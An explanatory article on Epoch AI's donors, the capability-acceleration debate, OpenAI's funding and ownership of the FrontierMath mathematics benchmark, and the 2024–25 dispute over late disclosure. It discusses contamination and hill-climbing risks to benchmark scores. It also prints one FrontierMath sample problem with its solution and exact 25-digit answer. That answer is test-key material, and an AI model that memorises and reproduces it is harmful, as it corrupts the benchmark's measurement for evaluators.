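# Epoch AI, OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, and the founding of Mechanize

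## Epoch AI, its donors and the worry about speeding up AI, 2022 to 2024

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organisation, founded in 2022, that measures progress in artificial intelligence and tries to forecast it. Most of its money has come from donors concerned about the risks of AI. Two events led critics to question how that money was being used. In December 2024 Epoch disclosed that the AI company OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, and a month later it disclosed that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions. In April 2025 four Epoch employees left to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Critics described both events as part of a capability drift, in which an organisation funded to understand AI or reduce its risks comes to make AI more capable. Epoch rejects that description.

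### Origins and early work

In 2020 Jaime Sevilla, a Spanish doctoral student in AI at the University of Aberdeen, noticed that nobody was systematically tracking trends in the field. *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI* (Henshall, 2024) reports that Sevilla and a younger friend, Pablo Villalobos, spent their spare hours going through hundreds of academic papers and noting how much computing power and data had gone into each important model. Volunteers joined them, and early in 2022 the group published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which covered the training compute (the total calculation used to train a model) of more than 100 systems. The paper did well, and in April the volunteers decided to become an organisation.

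Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues announced Epoch in June 2022. In *Announcing Epoch*, they said they wanted to clarify when and how "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that affects society as much as the industrial revolution did. Their intended audiences were grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers. Epoch worked closely from the start with Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. Tom Davidson, who worked at Open Philanthropy, also advised Epoch.

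Much of Epoch's early output was data. By the end of 2023 its database covered more than 800 machine learning systems, and its *2023 Impact Report* lists 19 papers, reports and tools from that year. Some tracked inputs, such as the computing performance per dollar of machine learning chips, which had doubled about every 2.1 years. Others looked for limits to scaling, which means improving models by training them with more compute and data. Epoch had already warned in a November 2022 study that developers might soon run short of useful data. It also produced forecasts, including an interactive model that, Henshall reports, gave even odds of transformative AI by 2033.

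Governments quickly took up this work. Epoch advised the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and the Dutch government cited it in a policy paper on generative AI. The EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI both set a threshold of training compute above which stricter rules apply, and setting such a threshold requires figures of the kind Epoch collects. Lennart Heim, who had moved from Epoch to the RAND Corporation, told Henshall that no other database was as exhaustive or rigorous, though as a member of Epoch's founding team he is not a disinterested judge. AI companies also cited Epoch, according to its own report, including Google in its announcement of the chatbot Bard and the chipmaker Nvidia on its blog.

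### What the donors paid for

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, made four grants to Epoch up to April 2024, totaling about $13.2 million. Epoch AI's *Funders*, which covers donations of $70,000 or more, lists only one other donor for those years, Carl Shulman, who gave $100,000. Open Philanthropy therefore supplied about 99% of the money from these large donations.

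| Date on Epoch's list | Amount | Kind of grant | Purpose, as the funder described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support | Study trends in machine learning and forecast transformative AI |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | Specific project | "Worldview investigations" related to AI |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support | Study trends to understand the pace of AI progress; help forecast advanced AI and its economic effects |
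| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support over two years | As in April 2023 |

The funder filed all four under the same heading, "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". The heading appears in Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* (2022), in Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — AI Worldview Investigations* and in the note that Open Philanthropy published on the April 2023 grant. It appears again in Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* (2025), the entry for the $4.13 million grant by a foundation that gives on Open Philanthropy's advice. (Good Ventures dates that award to February 2025, ten months later than Epoch does.)

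The later charge depends on how one reads these descriptions. The donors paid for trend studies and forecasts, judging by the stated purposes, and Epoch delivered them. But the heading implies that they gave because they feared what advanced AI might do, and presumably hoped that better knowledge of its pace would help. Nothing in the descriptions required Epoch to slow AI down or barred it from working for AI companies. Three of the four grants were general support, which leaves the choice of projects largely to the recipient.

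The descriptions also don't mention building tests for AI models, though the funder seems to have had some interest in them. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy invited researchers to study what large language models can do in the real world (Cotra 2023, *Two New Requests for Proposals*). It explained in a later call for proposals that many plans for governing AI take effect only once a model reaches some level of capability, so they need accurate tests.

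Epoch wanted to depend less on one donor. In its 2023 report, it set a goal of finding one or two more funders to secure its independence, and suggested that some of the money might come from commissioned work. The OpenAI contract followed in 2024.

### How measurement can speed up AI

A capability externality occurs when work done for safety or public understanding has the side effect of making AI systems more capable or speeding up their development. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) warned safety researchers that naive attempts to make AI safer can backfire, and asked them to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. They also recommended building datasets and benchmarks, because these make a research goal concrete and draw a large community to work on it. This is a problem if the benchmark measures general ability, since that community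 will then be working on capabilities.

Trend research can have this side effect too. One of Epoch's 2023 papers, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compiled techniques for improving a model after its main training. Several gave gains equivalent to 10 or even 100 times more training compute, while adding less than a tenth of the original compute. Regulators can learn from the paper that a compute threshold will miss some capable models, but developers can also use it as a list of techniques to try, with the extra compute each one needs. Open Philanthropy collaborated on the paper, so the donor knew at first hand that Epoch's research could help both groups.

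Within two days of Epoch's launch, a commenter on the announcement, ofer, asked how it decided what to publish, since getting more people "hyped about scaling up" models could do harm. Ofer pointed out that The Economist had featured Epoch's data in an article titled "The blessings of scale". Sevilla replied that any member of staff could object to a planned publication. If the staff then concluded that the harm outweighed the benefit, Epoch would not publish, and if they could not agree, they would consult trusted partners. Epoch shared some unpublished work privately with selected readers. Pressed on how often this had mattered, Sevilla recalled three long discussions that had changed nothing of substance, and at least three occasions when Epoch had dropped a project or cut information to avoid drawing attention to a topic.

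He also thought that people in AI safety had become too reluctant to talk. In his view, large companies already had huge incentives to scale, so a few more charts were unlikely to influence them, but people working on safety would benefit from seeing the best available estimates.

Christiano (2023) developed this argument more fully in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. Paul Christiano had helped to start ARC Evals, a team that tested models for dangerous abilities, and he counted tests and their results among the information worth sharing. He argued that better information reduces risk, because developers who underestimate their own models take too few precautions and governments act mainly on what AI can visibly do. He thought published results mostly inform outsiders, since the people pushing AI forward already know their models well. He also expected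 slower progress later to offset some of the acceleration. For agents built on language models, he guessed that a day gained now would mean half a day lost later, because the easy improvements would be gone. He valued the later time more, since researchers would then have dangerous systems to study.

Christiano also considered the harms. Investors who had underrated AI might put in more money, and better tests might show researchers where to focus. He thought the benefits were five to ten times larger, but he called this a "wild guess" and had no data behind it. Much of the argument rests on the claim that publication mainly helps outsiders, which holds only to the extent that outsiders have access. The argument therefore fits a public database better than a test that one developer pays for and can inspect while its competitors cannot.

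### Benchmarks and misleading scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with known ways of grading, that researchers use to compare AI models. For example, a benchmark might have 100 mathematics problems. Its makers could give a developer 80 of them, with answers, and withhold the other 20 as a holdout set.

If the 80 problems and their answers get into the training data of the developer's next model, which is called contamination, the model might score 95% on those problems, largely from memory, and 50% on the holdout set. The lower score is the better measure of the model's ability.

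Hill-climbing is subtler because the developer never trains on the answers. The developer runs 20 versions of a model on the 80 problems, keeps the version with the highest score, makes new variants of it and repeats. Some of the apparent gain is luck. If every version can solve half of such problems, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 80), or about 5.6 percentage points, and the best of 20 independent results will be near 60%. On the holdout set, that version's score will tend to drop back to 50%.

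But one of the versions may really be better than the rest. If so, the benchmark has helped the developer find an improvement, and the holdout score will rise too. A holdout set can therefore expose an inflated score, but it can't stop a developer from using a good benchmark to improve its models. With FrontierMath, critics questioned both whether OpenAI's scores were honest and whether the problems helped OpenAI build stronger models.

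### The people and what they had published

Sevilla, Epoch's director, was also involved in research on catastrophic risk. On his website he listed himself as director of the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-language organisation concerned with global catastrophes, and as an affiliate of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He told Henshall that he hoped to lay a basis for "thoughtful action guided by evidence" on AI, as the economist William Nordhaus had done for climate change.

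Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder and the associate director, came from a similar background. Epoch AI's launch post, *Announcing Epoch*, mentions his earlier work at MIT, at the forecasting platform Metaculus and at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre known for its work on existential risk. In 2023 he and Ege Erdil, another Epoch researcher, reviewed the arguments that AI could cause explosive economic growth. They found that, under leading theories of growth, AI able to replace workers in most tasks could raise growth rates in the richest economies about tenfold. They left open how far regulation and physical bottlenecks would limit that growth.

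Erdil nonetheless expected this to take a long time. *AI Timelines*, a dialogue published by Habryka, Cotra and colleagues in November 2023, included three forecasters' median estimates of when AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI said 4 years, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy 13, and Erdil 40. Erdil generally distrusted arguments with wild conclusions. He gave about a 50% chance that models based on growth in compute captured most of what mattered, and said that if they did, his forecast would look much like Cotra's. If they did not, he saw no other clear path to such AI and expected it much later. He also doubted that models would soon get much better at transferring skills between tasks. A later commenter on *AI Timelines* judged that progress had been substantially faster than in Erdil's median scenario.

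Matthew Barnett worked with Besiroglu on the "direct approach", a method for estimating the compute needed to train AI that can substitute for people in most economically useful tasks. The estimates ranged from 10^27 to 10^41 operations, so the 2033 date derived from this work deserves little weight by itself. In 2023 Barnett also argued publicly that an indefinite pause in AI development would probably do more harm than good. Besiroglu and Erdil's research was mostly about what AI would do to the economy and when, and a reader could have agreed with all of it and still wanted AI to come more slowly.

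Epoch has since treated such differences as normal. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla wrote that the staff were split on whether advancing AI would be good for society and that the organisation was "decidedly neutral". He conceded that many of its projects may advance the state of the art, but said this was not their goal. Epoch would go on doing work that sped AI up or slowed it down, provided that the main purpose was public understanding. This position is hard to reconcile with the 2022 publication policy, under which staff were supposed to weigh the harm each piece of work might do. An organisation that takes no view on whether faster AI is good or bad has no obvious way to decide whether speeding it up counts as a harm.

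## How OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and how it was built, 2024

By 2024 the standard mathematics benchmarks had become too easy to tell the best language models apart. Top models scored more than 90% on GSM8K, which consists of school word problems, and on MATH, which consists of competition problems. Epoch wanted a test that would stay hard for longer. In November 2024, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a collection of new problems that would typically take a specialist hours or days, and reported that none of the six models tested solved more than 2% of them. Scientific American reports that Epoch hired Elliot Glazer, its lead mathematician, for the project in September 2024, soon after he finished his doctorate.

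Epoch sorts the original problems into three tiers by difficulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the tiers as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suitable for an advanced graduate student.

### Problems that a program can grade

Mathematicians usually show they have solved a problem by writing a proof, but having another mathematician read each one would be too slow and expensive for a benchmark that Epoch wants to run on every new model. Each FrontierMath problem therefore has one definite answer, such as a whole number, a matrix or an algebraic expression, and a short program compares the model's answer with the correct one. Under the current rules, set out in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a model may reason at length and run Python code before submitting a small Python function, which has 30 seconds to return the answer. A model earns one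 point for a correct answer and none otherwise, however good its reasoning.

This format favours some branches of mathematics. Heather Macbeth, who read the original paper in launch week, noted that number theory and combinatorics, where answers are often numbers, made up about 34% of the subject labels, and that the paper acknowledged the bias against fields such as analysis and geometry. The comments are in the Zulip Chat Archive's *FrontierMath, a benchmark for evaluating advanced mathema...* (2024), a discussion among users of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

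Solvers can also guess a numerical answer. Epoch required that a solver who had not done the mathematics have less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly, and its reviewers looked for shortcuts. Jaerviniemi, who wrote problems for the benchmark, said that a simple simulation might get three digits right for one of them, but the answer needed six. Jaerviniemi also quoted another contributor, Evan Chen, who had seen the organisers be "pretty ruthless" in rejecting problems that a solver could solve by extrapolating from a few small cases. Chen, writing as vEnhance (2024) in *FrontierMath*, compared the design with that of mathematical olympiads, whose organisers want every problem to require a new idea and who avoid problems that textbook techniques can solve.

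Finally, every problem had to be new and unpublished, to prevent contamination. An expert then reviewed it for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty.

### A sample problem

Epoch AI has published one problem from each fifth of the difficulty range, with full solutions, in *FrontierMath problems*. The second hardest is to find a polynomial p of degree 19 for which the equation p(x) = p(y) has an unusual graph.

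The equation is always true when x = y, so its graph always contains that straight line. For most polynomials the rest of the graph is one single curve. Here the graph must break into at least three pieces, and they must not all be straight lines. A smaller case shows how a graph can break up. If p(x) = x³ − 3x, then

p(x) − p(y) = (x − y)(x² + xy + y² − 3),

and the graph consists of a line and an ellipse. This cubic belongs to a well-known family, the Chebyshev polynomials (rescaled so that the leading coefficient is 1). The member of the family with degree 19 gives a line and nine ellipses, ten pieces in all, so it meets the requirement.

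Most of the published solution proves that no other polynomial meets the problem's conditions. It uses a 1911 theorem by William Burnside about ways of rearranging a prime number of objects, which applies because 19 is prime. With some further argument, this leaves only two kinds of polynomial. One behaves like x¹⁹ and gives 19 straight lines, which the problem excludes, and the other is the Chebyshev kind. A few extra conditions, such as a coefficient of −19 for x, then determine the polynomial, and the solver has to give its value at x = 19.

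That last step is easy. The sequence starts with 2 and 19, and each new number is 19 times the latest one minus the one before it, which gives 359, 6,802 and so on. After 18 steps the result is 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179, the only number the grader checks.

Nobody will guess a 25-digit number by luck, but a model that recognised the Chebyshev pattern could compute it with a few lines of code and get full marks without using Burnside's theorem. Other problems carry the same risk. The post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* was written by someone who had helped choose problems for competitions with numerical answers and had found it surprisingly hard to make such problems creative. The writer suspected that many FrontierMath problems needed careful calculation more than ideas. A contributor to the benchmark replied that the problems varied greatly in how guessable they were,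 which made it hard to know what a score of 30% or 60% meant.

### Early signs of errors

Before the launch, Epoch had a second reviewer check a random sample of the problems. About 1 in 20 needed correction, a rate that Besiroglu and colleagues compared with the error rates of other large benchmarks. They promised more expert review and bounties for anyone who found mistakes.

The public samples suggest that this figure was optimistic. The hardest, about how often one quantity exceeds another across the prime numbers, contained a formula that made no sense as written. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes spotting the mistake in five minutes, about four months after the problem became public, and apparently being the first to report it. The mathematician who wrote the problem accepted the correction but thought that models had understood what the formula was meant to be.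 Epoch AI also thanks three readers for finding errors in its code and solution for the easiest sample. Two faulty problems out of five are too few to establish an error rate, but outsiders could check only those five, and Epoch's own audit in 2026 found errors in far more than 1 in 20 problems.

### Who wrote the problems, and under what rules

More than 60 mathematicians contributed, including professors, people who had written questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Terence Tao, one of the medallists, wrote several problems.

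Epoch advertised for some of its authors in *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*. It sought up to three people with doctoral-level mathematics and some skill in Python, who would write questions, review one another's, and report to Ege Erdil. A full-time author would receive $2,000 a month plus $300 for each of the easiest acceptable questions and up to $1,000 for each of the hardest. Based on a pilot, Epoch expected this to total about $10,000 a month, so most of an author's pay depended on output. Earning the remaining $8,000 would take 8 of the hardest questions a month or about 27 of the easiest. Epoch expected each full-time author to write 30 to 100 questions over the whole project. Three authors could have produced 90 to 300, so Epoch may at first have planned a much smaller team than the 60 it ended up with.

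For security, Epoch had contributors sign confidentiality agreements and keep questions and answers off any service that might store them on someone else's servers, including Slack, Discord and Google Drive. It also told them not to discuss the problems by email or use the shared editing and coding services Overleaf and Colab.

These rules guarded against leaks, but they did not prevent Epoch itself from giving the problems to an AI company. A mathematician who had been told to avoid Google Drive could reasonably have assumed that no AI company would get a copy. The advertisement did not name a sponsor, and many contributors did not know that an AI company was paying.

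### From a pilot to OpenAI's commission

Nat Friedman, a technology investor and former chief executive of GitHub, provided the first money for FrontierMath by funding a pilot. Epoch AI mentions this in a footnote to *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, its January 2025 account of its contract with OpenAI. People often say that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and Epoch uses the same shorthand in *FrontierMath*, a page about a later set of unsolved problems, where it writes that OpenAI funded the creation of the original tiers.

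Little else about the pilot is public. Someone who advised Epoch at the time later recalled that the team had been focusing on olympiad-level problems and that he had urged it to aim for research level. Friedman's funding may have been small, since he isn't on Epoch AI's list of funders, which omits donations below $70,000. The list includes $200,000 from Leopold Aschenbrenner for a "pilot for new benchmark", but Epoch dates that to January 2025, after FrontierMath was released. It also includes a small benchmark pilot with Anthropic in 2024, without specifying the benchmark.

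After the pilot, Epoch needed much more money. It approached several potential funders, whom it has not named. It is not known whether Open Philanthropy was among them. Epoch reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied technical expertise as well as funding. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, which became the core of the benchmark.

Epoch announced FrontierMath before it had finished the commissioned work. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the benchmark had 180 problems in a version from 26 November 2024 and 290 in one from the end of February 2025.

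In March 2025 Open Philanthropy paid $70,000 for improvements to FrontierMath. The grant was much smaller than its others to Epoch, but a donor worried about AI risk was now paying directly for work on a benchmark whose core problems OpenAI owned.

### The contract

The contract itself is not public. The terms below are those that Epoch AI disclosed in January 2025.

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Ownership | OpenAI owns the 300 problems, including the holdout set |
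| OpenAI's access | It sees all statements and solutions, except the solutions to 50 holdout problems |
| Testing | Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results |
| Sharing | Epoch may not show the questions or answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission |
| Naming the sponsor | Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose its involvement publicly |
| Telling contributors | Epoch was free to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work |

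Epoch points out that clients typically own the work they commission, and the ownership clause by itself would probably have troubled few people. Epoch's right to test models and publish the results also gave it real independence, because OpenAI could not block a poor score for one of its own models or a good one for a competitor's.

Together, the terms on access and sharing meant that FrontierMath could help OpenAI with hill-climbing in a way that it could not help other companies. OpenAI could test as many experimental models on the problems as it liked, at any time, and study the worked solutions when a model failed. Competitors, who had no such access, had to go through Epoch to get a score, as Google DeepMind did in 2026 for a mathematical assistant it had built, and a score is little help in improving a model. The sharing clause also limits what the public can learn. Releasing problems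 once every leading model can solve them would let mathematicians judge what the models had achieved, but Epoch cannot simply do so.

Epoch's summary contains no restriction on what OpenAI may do with the problems it receives. In January 2025 Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. The holdout set protected the scores more reliably because it did not depend on OpenAI's word. However, Epoch was still finalising the set's 50 problems when it published the terms, more than two months after the launch.

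### What OpenAI may have paid

Neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI has published how much OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. Epoch's list of funders includes OpenAI's payment for developing the benchmark but gives no amount. The figure usually repeated, $400,000 to $2 million, is an estimate that a member of an online forum made in January 2025 from two of Epoch's job advertisements. The estimate combines $100,000 for a project leader, a fee for each of 1,000 problems, and $2,000 a month for each full-time contractor over three months, plus a percentage for overheads.

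| Case | Fee per problem | Full-time contractors | Overheads | Estimate for 1,000 problems | Same method for 300 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $300 | None | None | About $400,000 | About $190,000 |
| Middle | $500 | 10 | 30% | About $900,000 | About $400,000 |
| High | $1,000 | 60 | 50% | About $2 million | About $1.1 million |

The assumption of 1,000 problems is almost certainly wrong, since OpenAI commissioned 300. The larger figure seems to come from *Senior Mathematician, AI Benchmarking*, Epoch AI's advertisement for someone to lead a seven-month project at $200,000 a year. That project was to produce about 1,000 problems, from high-school competition level to graduate level, and Epoch described FrontierMath as one of its "separate but related" efforts. The last column of the table repeats the forum member's calculation with 300 problems and keeps the other figures unchanged,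 including a leader's salary that may belong to the advertised project.

The corrected figures are estimates of what the work cost Epoch, and they leave out the time of permanent staff such as Besiroglu and Erdil. OpenAI may have paid more. Epoch's stated policy is to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that it doesn't subsidise its partners, and to spend any profit on its public research.

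The range gives some idea of how badly Epoch needed a sponsor. FrontierMath would have cost about a twentieth of Open Philanthropy's two-year grant of April 2024 at the lowest figure in the table and about half at the highest. At the low end, Epoch could probably have funded the benchmark on its own by giving up a few other projects, and it would then have owned the problems. At the high end, it would have had to give up much of its research.

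### What readers learned at the launch

The low scores attracted the most attention. The models tested included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Besiroglu and colleagues wrote that they had given the models ample time to think and let them run code. If the benchmark then had about as many problems as the version from later that month, a score of 2% meant three or four correct answers.

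Auguste Poiroux, another participant in the Zulip Chat Archive discussion, thought the test was less generous than it sounded. Each model had one attempt per problem and a limit of 10,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Poiroux noted from the paper that Claude, GPT-4o and xAI's Grok had hit the limit in more than 45% of their answers. OpenAI recommended allowing at least 25,000 tokens for o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers. Epoch now allows a million. The models of 2024 would surely still have failed most of the problems with a larger budget, but the launch figure probably understated what they could do, and it is a poor baseline for later models, which had much higher token limits.

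The publicity also made the benchmark look harder than it was. Epoch quoted Tao, who called the problems "extremely challenging", and Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, who said he had no idea how to solve the ones he had looked at. Both had looked at research-level problems, as the announcement stated. In December Jason Rute, another participant in the Zulip discussion, relayed Glazer's clarification that about a quarter of the benchmark was roughly at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, without requiring proofs.

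Epoch told readers that the problems were unpublished, apart from a few samples. In launch week, Rute asked whether the problems were public and how Epoch would keep them out of training data. Another participant answered with a post in which Jaime Sevilla had written that Epoch was not sharing the dataset publicly, apart from some examples, and added, "We take data contamination very seriously." Ars Technica reported that the questions remained unpublished so that AI companies could not train on them.

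Many people concluded that only Epoch had the problems. A commenter on the forum Hacker News expected Epoch to keep the questions and answers fully private and run all the tests itself. The only risk the commenter saw was that Epoch would have to send the questions to a company's servers to test its model, and the company might retrieve them from its logs. The commenter thought this unlikely, and the logs would not have contained Epoch's solutions.

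Sevilla's statement was accurate, since Epoch had not shared the dataset with the public. But the contract entitled OpenAI to the questions and solutions, and Epoch did not disclose this in the announcement. Epoch had asked before the launch for permission to name OpenAI but did not receive it until December, so it added the acknowledgement and conflict-of-interest statement at the end of the announcement later. In the Zulip discussion, Rute also asked why Epoch had created the benchmark. Another participant, Quinn, admired Epoch's forecasting tools but didn't know why a mathematics test fell within its mandate either. Quinn planned to ask the paper's first author the next time they met in Berkeley.

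## The dispute over late disclosure, December 2024 and January 2025

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI presented o3, a new reasoning model, and reported that it had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. Epoch did not explain until late January 2025 that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions. By then a contractor had complained publicly and Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, had apologised.

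### From the first paper to the clarification

Epoch AI posted its FrontierMath paper on arXiv on 7 November and published the launch announcement on its website a day later. The first four versions of the paper did not acknowledge support from OpenAI. The fifth, which Epoch posted on 20 December about seven hours before the o3 broadcast, added one sentence: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." Besiroglu also thanked OpenAI on X that day and wrote that the company had "recently" given permission to mention it.

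The new sentence didn't mention money, ownership or access to the problems. As one commenter remarked, "support" could mean many things besides funding. But some people remember the December disclosure as fuller than it was. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, a post from January, describes the revised paper as revealing that OpenAI had paid for everything and had exclusive access to most of the hardest problems. Epoch says it did not explain ownership and access until January.

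In mid-January a user called meemi posted a short complaint on LessWrong, a forum where people worried about AI risk often debate it. Meemi wrote that many of the contractors who had worked on FrontierMath did not know about OpenAI's funding, and that Epoch had not told them even on 20 December. Some of the paper's named authors, meemi added, had probably not known either. Meemi had also heard second-hand that OpenAI held the problems and answers and used them for validation, which can mean checking models during development. Meemi knew of no agreement that stopped OpenAI from training on the problems and answers.

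Besiroglu replied in the comments, confirming the funding and writing that Epoch had "made a mistake in not being more transparent". He said that the contract had restricted what Epoch could disclose until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have made openness with its contributors a condition of signing. He acknowledged that OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions, but said the company had agreed verbally not to train on them. He also said that Epoch had a holdout set OpenAI had not seen.

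Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, corrected the last point almost at once. On 19 January, bruce, who kept a running summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, recorded Glazer's statement that the holdout set did not exist yet. Glazer thought OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on the new problems.

The press covered the dispute within days. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported Besiroglu's apology and noted that the contributors' confidentiality agreements covered only the problems. Meyer's (2025) Fortune article of 21 January, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who wanted to know what the business arrangements had been and whether OpenAI had trained on the material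 "directly or indirectly". OpenAI had not answered Fortune's question about this when the article was published.

By 24 January both organisations had given fuller accounts. Besiroglu apologised again on X, and Epoch AI published the clarification that set out the main terms of the contract. In it, Epoch conceded that it had "not communicated clearly enough" about its relationship with OpenAI and said that OpenAI had commissioned a further set of even harder problems. Epoch was also contacting contributors individually. Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath in developing o3.

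### Where Epoch's statements conflict

Epoch's staff gave different accounts of the same facts over these five weeks.

| Subject | Earlier statement | Later statement |
|---|---|---|
| What Epoch could tell contributors | The contract "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing the funding source and OpenAI's access (Besiroglu, mid-January) | The contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work (clarification) |
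| Whether the holdout set existed | A holdout set "enables us to independently verify model capabilities" (Besiroglu, mid-January) | Epoch was still developing it (Glazer, 19 January) and finalising its 50 problems (clarification) |
| Who paid for the holdout set | It was independently funded (Besiroglu, 20 December) | OpenAI commissioned the problems and owns them (clarification) |
| What OpenAI could see of it | OpenAI had not seen it (Besiroglu, mid-January) | OpenAI would receive the problems but not the solutions (clarification) |

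The two statements about contributors can both be true. The contract stopped Epoch from naming OpenAI, but not from saying that an AI company was paying. Besiroglu mentioned in his comment that Epoch had told "some mathematicians" about funding from an AI lab, though not systematically and without naming the lab. But anyone who read only his comment would have blamed the contract for the contributors' ignorance, while the clarification shows that Epoch was responsible for much of it. In June 2025 Epoch added that it had told only those who asked, which contributors who suspected nothing would have had little reason to do.

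The clarification states that Epoch could have mentioned a sponsor from the AI industry, but not whether it could have added that the sponsor would receive the problems and solutions. Many contributors would presumably have cared more about the sponsor's access than about its funding.

The statements about the holdout set are harder to reconcile. Besiroglu edited his comment to make OpenAI's lack of access clearer, but he wrote about the set in the present tense while his colleague was describing it as unfinished. Perhaps he was thinking of the plan that Epoch and OpenAI had agreed on. The claim of independent funding is more puzzling, since the clarification treats the 50 problems as part of OpenAI's commission and does not mention the earlier claim. Another funder could have paid for problems that OpenAI owned, but Epoch didn't say that one had.

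These differences mattered because the holdout set was Epoch's main answer to anyone who doubted OpenAI's score. The wrong version was still circulating on 26 January, when Jason Rute, an AI researcher who follows mathematical benchmarks closely, linked to Epoch's full explanation and then defended Epoch partly by saying it still had problems OpenAI had "never seen".

### What contributors knew and how they reacted

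The most serious complaint concerned the mathematicians who wrote the problems. One LessWrong commenter asked why Epoch had not told them about the sponsor if it was free to, and suspected that it had kept quiet because some would have refused to take part. The commenter thought even more would have refused if they had known the sponsor was OpenAI, which had a poor reputation among people worried about AI risk. On this view, an apology could not undo the harm, because some mathematicians had already done work they would have turned down.

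Meemi agreed that some contributors would have declined but doubted that Epoch had planned to keep OpenAI's funding from them. About 20 people worked at Epoch, and those who recruited the mathematicians may not have attended the meetings with OpenAI or thought through what the agreement implied. The commenter replied that no plan was necessary. If nobody at Epoch had been reluctant to mention the sponsor, the contributors would probably have found out somehow. This seems right, though the reluctance could also have come from caution about a confidentiality clause that staff knew only roughly.

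Meemi made a smaller point, that many people accept less pay from a nonprofit funded mostly by charitable grants than they would for a project commissioned by OpenAI. Some contributors may therefore have given a wealthy company a discount without knowing it.

Few contributors described their own reactions in these discussions. One who did, a mathematician who does research on AI safety, commented on *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*. They had correctly guessed from early hints that a company was behind the project, and thought OpenAI was the obvious candidate. They judged that FrontierMath did less for safety relative to capabilities than the rest of their work, and drafted an email withdrawing from the project but never sent it. Looking back, they were glad to have stayed, because working on something with a direct impact had taught them a lot, "even if the sign of the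 impact is ambiguous".

Another contributor was less satisfied. When a commenter urged Epoch to get written confirmation of OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems, the contributor replied that a written promise would not be particularly reassuring either, because nobody outside OpenAI could easily check whether the company had kept it.

These are two of more than 60 contributors, and people who comment on LessWrong are more likely than most mathematicians to worry about AI risk. The first comment shows that an attentive contributor who knew the AI field well could work out who was paying, but a number theorist with no interest in AI companies would have found this much harder. Epoch conceded that many contributors did not know, but it has not said how many.

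### What readers thought the benchmark was

At the launch, many readers had assumed that only Epoch held the problems. One LessWrong commenter did not mind OpenAI's funding or access, but wrote angrily, "What does bother me is Epoch concealing this information." The commenter had thought FrontierMath was a private test and could not see why Epoch would lose so much trust to keep the secret. Another wrote that hiding such information was very similar to lying to the public, and saw little reason to believe OpenAI's later assurances. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer wrote that OpenAI had "secretly paid" for the benchmark in return for privileged access.

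Meemi thought the clarification's admission of unclear communication understated the problem, because Epoch had marketed FrontierMath as secure and as eliminating worries about contamination. The objection is strong. Keeping problems off the internet protects them from accidental contamination, but a reader who hears that nobody can train on a test will assume that the companies whose models are tested do not have a copy.

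Epoch's defence was that it had needed OpenAI's permission, which arrived only in December. That explains the missing acknowledgement, but not why Epoch publicised the benchmark's security before it could tell readers who had access. Epoch's current benchmark page states that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on formal proofs in Lean, had told the journal Science that if AI could get anywhere on the FrontierMath dataset, it would be "game over for mathematicians". Weeks later OpenAI announced a score of 25%. In Ericson and Rute (2025), *Open open benchmarks*, a discussion among Lean users on 26 January, Buzzard wrote that he had been "tricked" into the remark and that the affair was "just a publicity stunt". Rute sympathised, because Epoch had made it sound as if every problem were at research level when about a quarter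 were far easier. Buzzard wasn't looking for an apology and thought the episode "kind of funny". His deeper objection, which didn't depend on who had funded the benchmark, was that finding a number is not the same as doing mathematics.

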